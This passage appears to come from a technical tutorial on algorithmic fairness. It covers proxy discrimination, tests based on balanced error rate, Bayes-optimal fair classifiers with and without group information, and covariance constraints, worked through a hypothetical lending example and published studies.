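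Another score is the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two groups. For a function $f$ that guesses a person's group from their features, it is

$$\text{BER}(f) = \frac{P(f(X) = a \mid A = b) + P(f(X) = b \mid A = a)}{2}.$$

Here random guessing gives 0.5 and lower is better. Guessing by postcode gives 0.2.

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proved a theorem that connects this error rate to the 80% rule. Let $\beta$ be the share of the disadvantaged group that a decision rule approves. The features allow a rule with that $\beta$ to violate the 80% rule if and only if they also allow someone to guess group membership with

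$$\text{BER} \le \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta}{8}.$$

The proof uses a decision rule's approvals and rejections to guess group membership. If the rule approves a share $\beta$ of group B and a share $\pi$ of group A, we can guess that everyone it approves belongs to A and everyone it rejects belongs to B. This guess is wrong for $\beta$ of group B and $1 - \pi$ of group A, so its balanced error rate is $(\beta + 1 - \pi)/2$. If the decision rule violates the 80% rule, $\pi$ is at least $1.25\beta$, so the error rate is at most $1/2 - \beta/8$. Conversely, anyone who can guess group membership well enough can violate the 80% rule by approving everyone they guess is in group A.

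The lender approves half of group B, so the threshold is 0.4375. Using its decisions as guesses gives a balanced error rate of $(0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35$, which is below the threshold, as it must be for a rule with a ratio of 62.5%.

Feldman and colleagues use the theorem to certify data without inspecting anyone's model. An auditor trains the best possible predictor of $A$, and if its error rate is above the threshold, no rule with that approval rate can violate the 80% rule. A poor predictor could give false reassurance. Failing the test shows only that some rule based on those features could violate the 80% rule, not that every rule would, since a lottery among the same applicants would not.

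The test is also very demanding for selective employers. If an employer hires 2% of group B, the threshold is a balanced error rate of 0.4975, barely better than chance. If it also hires 10% of group A, the ratio of the two hiring rates is only 20%, a gross violation, but the decisions predict group membership poorly, with a balanced error rate of 0.46. Features that reveal little about a typical applicant's group can therefore produce very unequal outcomes.

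### How well models infer protected attributes

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured the AUC for predicting protected attributes in seven data sets common in fairness research. To test what happens when proxies are combined with biased labels, they switched some or all of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable in the training data, then trained ordinary models. They left the test data unchanged. The last three columns below give the resulting gap in true positive rates, in percentage points.

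| Data | Attribute | AUC for the attribute | Gap, original labels | Gap, 20% switched | Gap, all switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Adult (income) | Marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Compas (reoffending) | Race | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Crime (local crime rates) | Race | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| Folktables (employment) | Race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
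| German (credit) | Age | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| NIH (chest X-rays) | Sex | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin photographs) | Skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 16 | 28 |

Biased labels do the most damage where proxies are strong. When Ceccon and colleagues switched every favourable label in the disadvantaged group, the four cases with an AUC above 0.9 had gaps of 48 to 67 points. In Compas and Folktables, where the features contain much less information about race, the gap did not change significantly. Likewise, in the loan officer example, the officers' bias against group B became much more harmful once the model had postcodes. Collecting more data about the disadvantaged group did not help much. With the original labels, leaving that group out of the training data entirely made little difference to most of the gaps.

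Ordinary credit records can reveal much less. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) tried to predict the sex of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan from their other data. The best AUC was 0.65, and age was the strongest predictor. Navya and colleagues regard this as evidence of hidden discrimination, but their credit models came close to demographic parity and equalized odds, so the information about sex in the other data seems to have had little effect on the outcomes they measured.

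Text can be much more revealing, especially to a language model. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a neutral résumé for each of 100 jobs in Singapore. They then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that hinted at the applicant's sex and at one of four ethnic groups. None of the 4,100 résumés contained a name. Eighteen language models inferred ethnicity with F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997, and sex with scores between 0.911 and 0.980. (F1 penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases, and 1 is perfect.) The task is probably harder with real résumés, because the researchers deliberately chose clues that people would recognise.

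A text's wording can also reveal a protected attribute. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) had language models write German résumés from the same qualifications under different names. Predictive models could recover the applicant's gender even after anonymisation and an attempt to make the language gender-neutral. German text can reveal gender in many places because its grammar often marks it.

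### Why deleting proxies one by one fails

Languages were by far the strongest clue to ethnicity in the résumés Tan and colleagues studied. In tests with Gemini 3 Flash, removing the other clues made little difference, but removing the languages as well cut the model's F1 score for inferring ethnicity to 0.13. This drop does not show that deleting languages would equalise outcomes.

Language models can often infer a candidate's background from a résumé even when the languages listed don't reveal it. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave all 620 résumés the same language line, "English (Professional proficiency)", and varied only the text about community work, activities and interests. Nine language models identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were explicit. With the faintest clues, the success rate ranged from 9% to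 69%, depending on the model. Tan and colleagues had always removed languages last, so their test could not show how much the other clues reveal on their own.

It is less clear whether such inferences change hiring decisions. Tan and colleagues found that models favoured résumés with clues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Chen and Xiao found no detectable effect on shortlisting, but most of their models shortlisted everyone, which left little room to detect discrimination. The scores of minority and Anglo candidates also differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. When Chen and Xiao forced models to choose between two résumés, they got a selection ratio of 39%, but this effect disappeared when they allowed ties. Forced choice can't fully explain Tan and colleagues' result, since they allowed ties too.

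Many weak proxies can add up to a strong one. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B have a certain hobby. Guessing a person's group from that hobby alone would be right 60% of the time. With 25 such features, independent of one another within each group, a majority vote would be right about 85% of the time, and with 101, about 98%. An analyst who checked each feature separately might keep them all. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) therefore looks for parts of a model, including combinations of inputs, that both track the protected attribute and influence the output.

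Deleting every feature correlated with the attribute is rarely practical either. Yang and Dobbie observe that nearly all inputs in criminal justice correlate with race. Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies one at a time until a model could no longer predict the attribute. This weakened the effect of biased labels, but deletion may also remove features needed to predict the label.

The lender's credit record is both a proxy for group membership and the only feature the lender needs. Suppose the lender deletes it and relies instead on postcode, which is a stronger proxy. Because more northerners have strong records, 68% of them would repay, compared with 59% of southerners. The lender would therefore lend to all 1,000 northerners and give the other 300 loans to southerners chosen at random. It would approve 86% of group A and 44% of group B, so the gap in approval rates would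 grow from 30 to 42 points. The number of loans repaid would fall from 990 to 857.

Automatic variable selection carries a similar risk. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, warn that choosing a small set of predictors can increase disparities if the selection favours those that carry information about group membership. Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, recommend starting with all potentially relevant variables, including sensitive ones, so that analysts can see how a model affects different subgroups. This suits an audit, but a lender that kept race as an input in the finished model would breach the legal bans.

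### When using a proxy is objectionable

It is hard to say exactly which uses of a proxy are acceptable. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of a zip code, which one person may see as a stand-in for race and another as legitimate information for a decision. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys definitions based on statistical association, causal effects and intentions, and concludes that no single definition covers all the concerns.

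One test of fairness is to change only a person's protected attribute and check whether the decision changes. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) shows that this test can fail when some combinations of features are impossible. Suppose only women in a country may take three months of parental leave, and an employer there gives bonuses only to men. A woman who has taken the leave gets no bonus, but no man can share her other features, so the test detects no unfairness in her case even though the rule depends only on sex.

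Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, suggest changing the proxy instead. It is hard to say what changing someone's race would even mean, but easier to imagine changing their name or address. Their account uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A proxy is a variable that the protected attribute influences and that, in the analyst's judgement, should not affect the prediction. If $V$ is the proxy and $R$ the model's prediction, the model is free of proxy discrimination when

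$$P(R \mid do(V = v)) = P(R \mid do(V = v'))$$

for all values $v$ and $v'$. The expression $do(V = v)$ means setting the proxy to $v$ from outside, whatever would normally have determined it. This differs from comparing people who already have different values of $V$, since they may differ in many other ways.

Suppose that living in the south ($V = 1$) lowers a person's credit score $X$ by 30 points, perhaps because there are fewer banks there. Group membership also affects the score in other ways:

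$$X = gA - 30V + \text{noise}, \qquad R = \lambda_X X + \lambda_V V.$$

Moving someone to the south changes their prediction by $\lambda_V - 30\lambda_X$. This is zero only when $\lambda_V = 30\lambda_X$, which gives $R = \lambda_X(X + 30V)$. The model must therefore add 30 points to southerners' credit scores, which requires postcode as an input. Deleting postcode would leave the penalty in the credit score. Deletion is enough only if the proxy does not affect any of the remaining features. Even the corrected model does not guarantee demographic parity, because group membership still affects the score through $g$.

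The main difficulty is that somebody has to supply the causal graph. The lender cannot find the 30-point effect just by comparing scores in the north and south, because group membership influences both where people live and what scores they have. More data may not solve this problem. Hardt and colleagues constructed two scenarios that produce exactly the same data. Kilbertus and colleagues show that the two have different causal graphs, and that the best predictor can discriminate in only one of them.

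Even people who agree on the causal graph may disagree about which influences are acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable "resolving" if it passes on the influence of the protected attribute in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women did slightly better than men. Someone who thinks that women chose their departments freely will accept this explanation, but someone who thinks that they were steered towards certain subjects may not.

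## The best rule a group-blind classifier can reach

Deleting the attribute or its proxies does not give the two groups equal approval rates. A lender that wants equal rates has to refuse some people it would have approved and approve some it would have refused. How much accuracy the lender loses depends on whether it may look at group membership, and the loss can be calculated exactly in both cases if the lender knows the true probabilities. Statisticians call the most accurate possible rule Bayes-optimal. An algorithm that learns from data can approach this rule's accuracy but cannot exceed it.

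### What each approval does to accuracy and parity

Let $p(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$ be the true chance that an applicant with features $x$ will repay, and let $f(x)$ be the chance that the lender's rule approves them. For most applicants $f(x)$ is 0 or 1, but a lottery can give values in between. An approval turns out right with probability $p(x)$ and a refusal with probability $1-p(x)$, so the rule's accuracy is

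$$E[f(X)p(X) + (1-f(X))(1-p(X))] = E[1-p(X)] + E[f(X)(2p(X)-1)].$$

The first term on the right is the accuracy of refusing everyone. The second shows that approving an applicant instead of refusing them adds $2p(x)-1$ to the expected number of correct decisions. In the lending example, this is 0.8 for a strong record, 0.2 for a middling one and −0.2 for a weak one.

The parity gap has a similar form. By Bayes' theorem, group A's approval rate is $E[f(X)P(A=a \mid X)]/P(A=a)$. Subtracting the same expression for group B gives

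$$\text{gap} = E[f(X)w(X)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{P(A=a \mid X=x)}{P(A=a)} - \frac{P(A=b \mid X=x)}{P(A=b)}.$$

The weight $w(x)$ is positive when people with features $x$ make up a larger share of group A than of group B. Approving such people widens the gap, and approving people with a negative weight narrows it. The lender can compute $w(x)$ without knowing the applicant's group. It only needs to know how common each group is among people with the same features, which it can learn from training data.

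### Deriving the two rules

Suppose the lender wants the highest accuracy with no parity gap and a fixed number of loans. Lagrange's method turns each of the two constraints into a charge. Let $\mu$ be the charge for each loan, and let $\lambda w(x)$ be the charge for an approval's effect on the gap. The lender then maximises

$$E\big[f(X)\,(2p(X)-1-\mu-\lambda w(X))\big].$$

Nothing now links one applicant's decision to another's, so the lender should approve everyone for whom the expression in brackets is positive:

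$$2p(x)-1 > \mu + \lambda w(x).$$

If the two sides are equal, either decision is equally good, and a lottery among these applicants can make both constraints hold exactly. No other rule with the same number of loans and no gap can be more accurate, because it would have the same total penalty and so would exceed the maximum value of the expression being maximised.

The left side is the gain in accuracy from approving the applicant. On the right, $\mu$ reflects how scarce loans are, and is zero if the lender can make as many as it likes. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the accuracy lost, in percentage points, for each further point by which the gap narrows. If $\lambda$ is zero, everyone faces the same threshold. Otherwise the threshold varies with $w(x)$, rising for people who probably belong to group A and falling for those who probably belong to group B.

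Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived this moving threshold for group-blind classifiers. They also showed what happens when the classifier may use the protected attribute. Then $P(A=a)$ given everything the lender knows is either 1 or 0, so the weight is $1/P(A=a)$ for everyone in group A and $-1/P(A=b)$ for everyone in group B. With $p(x,a)$ for the chance of repaying given both features and group, the rule becomes

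$$2p(x,a)-1 > \mu + \frac{\lambda}{P(A=a)} \quad \text{in group A}, \qquad 2p(x,b)-1 > \mu - \frac{\lambda}{P(A=b)} \quad \text{in group B}.$$

When a classifier can use group membership, each group has one fixed threshold. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) treats this group-aware problem as a special case of the group-blind one, in which the probability of belonging to a group is always 0 or 1.

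The best pair of group thresholds is always at least as accurate as the best group-blind rule with the same parity gap and number of loans. A lender who knows each applicant's group can ignore it, so group-aware rules include every group-blind rule, and the best group-aware rule is a pair of group thresholds. Group thresholds have a second advantage when group membership helps to predict repayment, because $p(x,a)$ is then a better prediction than $p(x)$.

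Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, reach the same rules through the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. The lemma shows that a test detects the most real effects within a limit on false alarms by flagging the observations that offer the most detection per unit of false alarm. In a fair classifier, accuracy replaces detections and the parity gap replaces false alarms. The argument works for any disparity that is a weighted sum of approval chances, as most of the usual measures are. The p% rule also leads to a moving threshold, since for a fixed $p$ it too limits a weighted sum of approvals.

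Zeng and colleagues also proved that the gap never widens as $\lambda$ rises, so finding the right value takes only a one-dimensional search.

### The lending example with equal approval rates

If the lender makes 1,300 loans to 2,000 applicants and approves each group at the same rate, it approves 65% of each group. Its original rule decides correctly for 70.5% of applicants, because on average 990 borrowers repay and 420 of the people it refuses would have defaulted.

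The best group-aware rule is the earlier one that makes 650 loans to each group, starting with the best records. It is equivalent to setting a threshold on the chance of repaying of 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, with a lottery among people exactly at each threshold. Its accuracy is 67.5%. Here $\mu$ is 0 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, so closing the 30-point gap lowers accuracy by 3 points.

A group-blind lender sees only the record and the postcode. As the groups are the same size, $w(x)$ is twice the difference

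$$d(x) = P(A=a \mid X=x) - P(A=b \mid X=x),$$

and the best rule approves an applicant when

$$2p(x)-1 > 0.03 + 0.28\,d(x).$$

The table checks this condition for each kind of applicant.

| Applicants | $2p(x)-1$ | $d(x)$ | $0.03+0.28\,d(x)$ | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, north | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 440 of 440 |
| Strong, south | 0.8 | −0.23 | −0.03 | 260 of 260 |
| Middling, north | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 88 of 300 |
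| Middling, south | 0.2 | −0.60 | −0.14 | 300 of 300 |
| Weak, north | −0.2 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0 of 260 |
| Weak, south | −0.2 | −0.82 | −0.20 | 212 of 440 |

Middling northerners and weak southerners are on the boundary. The number of loans and the parity requirement together determine how many of each the lender can approve. It approves about 29% of the middling northerners and about 48% of the weak southerners. Borrowers repay about 948 loans, and accuracy is about 66.3%.

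Postcode acts as a proxy for group, which explains whom the rule refuses. Refusing a middling applicant lowers accuracy by the same amount in the north as in the south. But 80% of middling northerners belong to group A, so refusing them narrows the gap, whereas refusing middling southerners would widen it. Similarly, 91% of weak southerners belong to group B, compared with 38% of weak northerners.

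Both fair rules move a net 150 loans from group A to group B, but the blind rule changes more decisions to do so. With group thresholds, 150 people in group A lose loans, 150 in group B gain them and nobody else is affected. Under the blind rule, about 192 people in group B gain loans and 42 lose them, while in group A about 169 lose loans and 19 gain them. The extra gains and losses cancel out in each group's approval rate, but they reduce accuracy because each swap replaces a middling borrower with a weak one.

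Guessing each applicant's group from their postcode and applying the group thresholds to the guess would still leave a gap in approval rates. If the lender treated every northerner as a member of group A and every southerner as a member of group B, with the same lottery odds as before, it would approve 69% of group A and 59% of group B. The 10-point gap would remain because a fifth of each group would be treated as members of the other. The optimal blind rule makes up for these mistakes with a stronger correction.

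### Strong proxies and missing proxies

Postcode does not help predict repayment, but under parity it makes the best blind rule more accurate. If postcode matched group membership 70% of the time within each record level, instead of 80%, that rule would be 65.1% accurate. With a 90% match, it would be 67.0% accurate. With a perfect match, $d(x)$ would be 1 for every northerner and −1 for every southerner, and the blind rule would make the same decisions as the group-aware one, with an accuracy of 67.5%. The lender would then be applying different thresholds to groups A and B without having a column for group.

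Now suppose the lender removes postcode, perhaps to make the model fairer, and uses only the credit record. Middling records are equally common in both groups, and group A's surplus of strong records is as large as group B's surplus of weak ones. Approval rates can then be equal only if the lender approves the same share of strong records as of weak ones. The best rule that satisfies this refuses every middling record and approves about 93% of the strong records and 93% of the weak ones, chosen at random. Its accuracy is 56.0%, compared with 54.1% for approving 1,300 applicants entirely at random.

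This rule is absurd, but the arithmetic behind it is sound. For each weak borrower it approves, the lender has to approve a strong one, and such a pair repays 1.3 loans on average, compared with 1.2 for two middling borrowers. The lender has no other way to reach group B, so it has to ignore most of the information about repayment in the credit record. If the features carried no information about group, there would be no gap to close and parity would not reduce repayment. The reduction is large when the only clues to group membership are also the best clues to repayment.

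Relaxing the target helps a good deal. With 1,300 loans, the 80% rule allows approval rates of about 72% and 58%. The table gives the best accuracy for each set of inputs.

| What the lender may use | Equal rates | 80% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Record and group | 67.5% | 68.9% |
| Record and postcode | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Record only | 56.0% | 63.2% |

Zeng and colleagues proved that the trade-off curve is convex, so each further point of reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. With the record alone, closing the first 26 points of the gap lowers accuracy by 12 points, or 0.47 per point. Each of the last four points lowers it by 0.58, because by then the lender has no middling applicants left to refuse and must start refusing strong ones.

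According to Menon and Williamson's general account, the accuracy lost to parity depends on how many decisions change and on how far those applicants are from the lender's original threshold. Under the blind rule with postcode, about 423 decisions change, and each reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2. The total loss is about 85 correct decisions among 2,000 applicants, or 4.2 percentage points of accuracy. The loss tends to be large when the applicants most likely to repay are also the most likely to belong to group A. Otherwise, the lender's original rule may already be close to parity.

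### How the rule changes for equal opportunity

Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay. The weight therefore has to count future repayers instead of everyone:

$$p(x)\,v(x), \qquad v(x) = \frac{P(A=a \mid X=x, Y=1)}{P(A=a, Y=1)} - \frac{P(A=b \mid X=x, Y=1)}{P(A=b, Y=1)}.$$

If there is no limit on the number of loans, the rule is to approve when $2p(x)-1 > \lambda\,p(x)\,v(x)$, or equivalently when

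$$p(x) > \frac{1}{2-\lambda v(x)}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. As Menon and Williamson point out, the correction now multiplies the chance of repaying instead of being added to the threshold. Group membership still matters, but only through its probability among people who would repay. If the lender may use the attribute, $v(x)$ takes one value in each group and the rule again reduces to two fixed thresholds. Equalized odds adds a constraint on false positives, which brings a second multiplier and a second weight.

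In the lending example, equal opportunity lowers accuracy slightly more than demographic parity does. With 1,300 loans, the best group-aware rule has an accuracy of 67.4%. The best blind rule refuses about 77% of middling northerners, approves about 52% of weak southerners and has an accuracy of 65.9%. The loss is larger because many creditworthy people in group B have weak records. To approve enough of them, the lender must also lend to many people who will default, and group B gets more than half of the loans.

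### Why some people envy others in their own group

The blind parity rule was supposed to help group B, but 42 people in the group lose loans under it, and any of them could reasonably complain. They have middling records and would have had loans under the original rule. Now people in their own group with weak records get loans because they live in the south.

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, show that this is the normal result of an optimal blind rule. They call a classifier envy-free within groups if no group contains both people who lose an approval and people who gain one, compared with the unconstrained rule. Suppose that no combination of features reveals a person's group with certainty, and that scores vary smoothly enough to make ties negligible. Then the optimal fair rule creates envy unless it only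 adds approvals to those of the unconstrained rule or only removes them.

To close the gap, the rule refuses some people whose features are typical of group A and approves some whose features are typical of group B. Both sets of features occur in both groups, so if the rule makes both kinds of change, some members of each group lose and others gain.

If the lender in the example had unlimited money, the most accurate group-blind rule with equal approval rates would keep all 1,300 original loans and add 367 for weak southerners. It would approve 83% of each group with an accuracy of 66.8%, but 60% of the additional borrowers would default. A lender with exactly 1,300 loans must instead refuse one of the original borrowers for each new one it approves. All six kinds of applicant include members of both groups, so any group-blind rule that closes the gap in approval rates with the same number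 of loans will create envy in both groups.

Group thresholds avoid the problem because they never change the order of applicants within a group. Both group thresholds and the blind rule can cause resentment between groups, but the blind rule also adds complaints within each group.

The result is even stronger for predictions of a number, such as a salary. Divol and Gaucher prove that if the original predictions are distributed differently in the two groups, no group-blind prediction with the same distribution in both groups can keep everyone in their original order within each group. If one did, each person would have the same rank within their group under both predictions, so within each group the fair prediction would determine the original one. Since anyone's features could belong to either group, the conversion from fair to original would have to be the same in both groups. Equal distributions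 of fair predictions would then imply equal distributions of original ones, which contradicts the assumption that they differed.

The best group-blind rule can also reject a candidate when an employer's standard is low and accept the same candidate when the standard is higher. Divol and Gaucher construct problems in which this happens. It cannot happen without a fairness constraint or with optimal group thresholds, because everyone who passes at a higher standard then also passes at a lower one.

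### The cost of learning the rule from limited data

Real lenders have to estimate $p(x)$, $w(x)$ and the gap itself from a limited number of past cases. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, studied how much accuracy this loses compared with the optimal rule. They require an algorithm to keep the gap below a chosen limit $\alpha$ with high probability, whatever the data look like. Under some technical conditions, the extra error of their method is at most a constant times

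$$|\lambda|\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}} + \varepsilon_p^{\,1+\gamma} + (|\lambda|\,\varepsilon_w)^{1+\gamma}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the sampling error in measuring the gap, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of cases. The errors in estimating $p(x)$ and the weight are $\varepsilon_p$ and $\varepsilon_w$. The exponent $\gamma$ is larger when fewer people are close to the threshold.

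The multiplier $\lambda$ magnifies two of the three errors, and its size depends heavily on whether the classifier may use the protected attribute. For equal opportunity, the case that Hou and Zhang work out in full, $\lambda$ never exceeds 1 with the attribute, but without it $\lambda$ grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$ in some populations as the limit tightens. The lending example shows the same tendency on a small scale under demographic parity, where $\lambda$ is 0.10 with group membership, 0.14 with postcode and 0.58 with the credit record alone. When the features are weak predictors of group, narrowing the gap by one point requires changing many decisions, so a small mistake in measuring the gap has a large effect.

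A group-blind algorithm also has to estimate how likely each person is to belong to each group, whereas a group-aware one is given each person's group. Hou and Zhang prove that no other algorithm with the same guarantee can do substantially better in the worst case. If $\alpha$ is smaller than the estimation errors, then for any such algorithm there are populations on which its extra error will not shrink towards zero.

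They also ran simulations with 1,000 cases for training, 1,000 for adjusting the rule and a limit of 8 points on the equal opportunity gap. Their group-blind classifiers misclassified 31% of people on average, compared with 26% for the optimal rule. The gap was at most 9 points in 95% of runs, slightly above the limit. The method of Zeng and colleagues misclassified 27%, but its gap averaged 10 points and exceeded 20 in about 5% of runs. Much of the extra error therefore came from making the guarantee on the gap reliable. A lender who has to answer for one particular model may well accept this extra error, since a method that is fair on average can still produce an unfair model.

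### More groups, more outcomes and numerical predictions

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that the moving threshold remains optimal when a classifier must be fair with respect to several protected attributes at once.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, deal with more than two possible outcomes, such as approving an application, rejecting it or sending it to a human. For demographic parity, the best group-blind rule gives each outcome $i$ a score,

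$$P(Y=i \mid X=x) + \sum_{g} \lambda_{i,g}\left(1-\frac{P(A=g \mid X=x)}{P(A=g)}\right),$$

and picks the outcome with the highest. The sum runs over the groups $g$, and each multiplier $\lambda_{i,g}$ raises or lowers the score of outcome $i$ for people who probably belong to group $g$. If someone's features say nothing about their group, the two probabilities in the fraction are equal and the correction disappears.

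For numerical predictions, the group-aware solution gives someone at, say, the 70th percentile of their group a weighted average of the two groups' original 70th-percentile predictions. The group-blind solution has no such formula, but Divol and Gaucher show that it depends only on the person's original prediction and on a measure of how strongly their features point to one group, equivalent to $w(x)$. They find it by solving an optimal transport problem, which means finding the way to turn one distribution into another that minimizes a chosen penalty for the changes.

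Exact parity can make numerical predictions much less accurate, so *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) allows some disparity but penalizes it. The solution pairs people whose features point to different groups. Suppose one person has a predicted salary of \$40,000 and a weight of 1, and is paired with someone who has a predicted salary of \$30,000 and a weight of −0.5. Under exact parity, both would get a prediction of about \$33,300. The first person's prediction moves further because their features are more typical of their likely group.

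With a looser requirement, the result depends on how the penalty measures disparity. The squared Wasserstein distance grows with the distance between the two distributions. Penalising it moves everybody part of the way, so with a penalty weight of 1 the two predictions become \$36,000 and \$32,000. Total variation counts how many people get unequal predictions but ignores the size of the difference. Penalising it equalises pairs whose predictions need little change to match and leaves the rest alone. The Wasserstein penalty therefore gives most people a small part of the correction, while total variation puts all of it on some people and none on others. Generali Lince and colleagues regard these as different ideas of fairness.

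## Training with fairness constraints

Training algorithms normally look for the model that best fits the past cases. With a fairness constraint, the algorithm also uses the protected attribute to measure how differently a candidate model treats the two groups, and allows a somewhat worse fit to reduce the difference.

### The covariance constraint

Zafar and colleagues began with linear classifiers such as logistic regression. These multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results to get a score,

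$$d_\theta(x) = \theta_0 + \theta_1 x_1 + \dots + \theta_k x_k,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The classifier approves anyone with a positive score. People with a score of zero lie on the decision boundary, and everyone else's score is proportional to their distance from it. Training looks for the weights with the lowest loss $L(\theta)$, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the known labels.

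The p% rule is hard to add to this search. The loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill will reach the bottom. But the p% rule is not convex, so adding it can leave the algorithm stuck on the way. Approval rates also change only when someone crosses the boundary. A small change in the weights often moves nobody across, so the rule provides no information about which direction would help.

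Zafar and colleagues therefore constrain something smoother, the covariance between group membership and the score. Let $z_i$ be 1 if person $i$ belongs to group A and 0 if they belong to group B, and let $\bar{z}$ be group A's share of the $N$ people in the training data. The covariance is

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar{z})\,d_\theta(x_i) = \bar{z}(1-\bar{z})\left(\bar{d}_a-\bar{d}_b\right),$$

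where $\bar{d}_a$ and $\bar{d}_b$ are the groups' average scores. It is zero when the two averages are equal.

Take six applicants, three from each group. Those from group A have scores of 2, 1 and −1, and those from group B have 1, −1 and −2. Here $\bar{z}$ is 0.5, so each score counts half, with a plus sign for group A and a minus sign for group B:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{0.5(2+1-1) - 0.5(1-1-2)}{6} = \frac{1+1}{6} \approx 0.33.$$

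The classifier approves two of the three people in group A and one of the three in group B.

One version of the method looks for the most accurate model within a fairness limit $c$:

$$\text{minimise } L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -c \le \text{Cov} \le c.$$

The other looks for the fairest model within an accuracy limit. If $\theta^*$ are the weights from ordinary training, it solves

$$\text{minimise } |\text{Cov}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta) \le (1+\gamma)L(\theta^*).$$

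With $\gamma = 0.05$, for example, the loss may rise by up to 5%. Zafar and colleagues had the business necessity defence in mind, since an employer who can justify some disparity should still cause as little as possible. But a court need not accept a 5% rise in loss as the measure of what a business needs. A variant limits each person's loss separately, which can guarantee that the fair model refuses nobody the original model approved.

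Both versions are convex for linear classifiers. Group membership appears only in the $z_i$, which are used to choose $\theta$ but not to score new applicants.

### Results on the Adult and Bank data

Zafar and colleagues tested the constraint on two public data sets. Adult contains 45,222 people from US census records, and the task is to predict who earns more than \$50,000 a year. About 31% of the men do, compared with 11% of the women, so the women's rate is 36% of the men's. Bank contains 41,188 bank clients, and the task is to predict who will take out a term deposit. The protected attribute is age. Of clients between 25 and 60, 10% took out a deposit, compared with 34% of younger and older clients, a ratio of 30%.

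On both data sets, a tighter limit on the covariance brought the groups' rates of positive predictions closer together. At zero covariance, the ratio between those rates was about 100% on the training data. Another method, which resampled the training data, never reached a ratio of 80%. A penalised logistic regression from Kamishima and colleagues did about as well as the constraint, but it needed the protected attribute at prediction time.

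The constraint closed the gap differently on each dataset. On Adult, it moved some men into the low-income class and some women into the high-income class. On Bank, it only removed younger and older clients from the positive class, because this reduced accuracy less. A bank looking for subscribers would probably not want this. When Zafar and colleagues used the variant that protects existing positive predictions, the model instead added people from both groups to the positive class, but it was less accurate at the same p%.

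Yao, Zhou and colleagues later evaluated the same kind of constraint on new test data in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). On the Adult dataset, it reduced the parity gap from 18 points to 6 and accuracy from 83.8% to 81.0%. On the Bank dataset, the gap fell from 19 points to 4 and accuracy from 91.0% to 89.2%. They list the protected attribute among the features, so a model without it might lose more accuracy.

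On Bank, the constraint lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, which was most of the model's advantage over always predicting that a client would not subscribe. That baseline is right 88.7% of the time. The unconstrained model beat it by 2.3 points and the constrained model by only 0.5.

### When zero covariance leaves a gap

Equal average scores do not guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose retraining raises the score of group B's one approved applicant from 1 to 5 and leaves the other five scores unchanged. Both groups' scores now add up to 2, so the covariance is zero, but every decision is the same as before.

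The lending example shows another weakness. Suppose a strong credit record is coded as 1, a middling one as 0 and a weak one as −1, while living in the north is coded as 1 and in the south as 0. Group A's averages for credit record and postcode are then both 0.6 higher than group B's. The groups' average scores can be equal only if the weight on living in the north is the negative of the weight on the record. Living in the north therefore lowers an applicant's score as much as dropping one level in credit record, so a southerner with a middling or weak record ties with a northerner whose record is one level better.

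This determines the order of the applicants but not the cut-off, which depends on the intercept $\theta_0$. All three rules in the table have zero covariance.

| Who gets a loan | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except weak northerners | 84% | 90% | 93% |
| All strong records and middling southerners | 56% | 44% | 79% |
| Strong southerners only | 10% | 16% | 62.5% |

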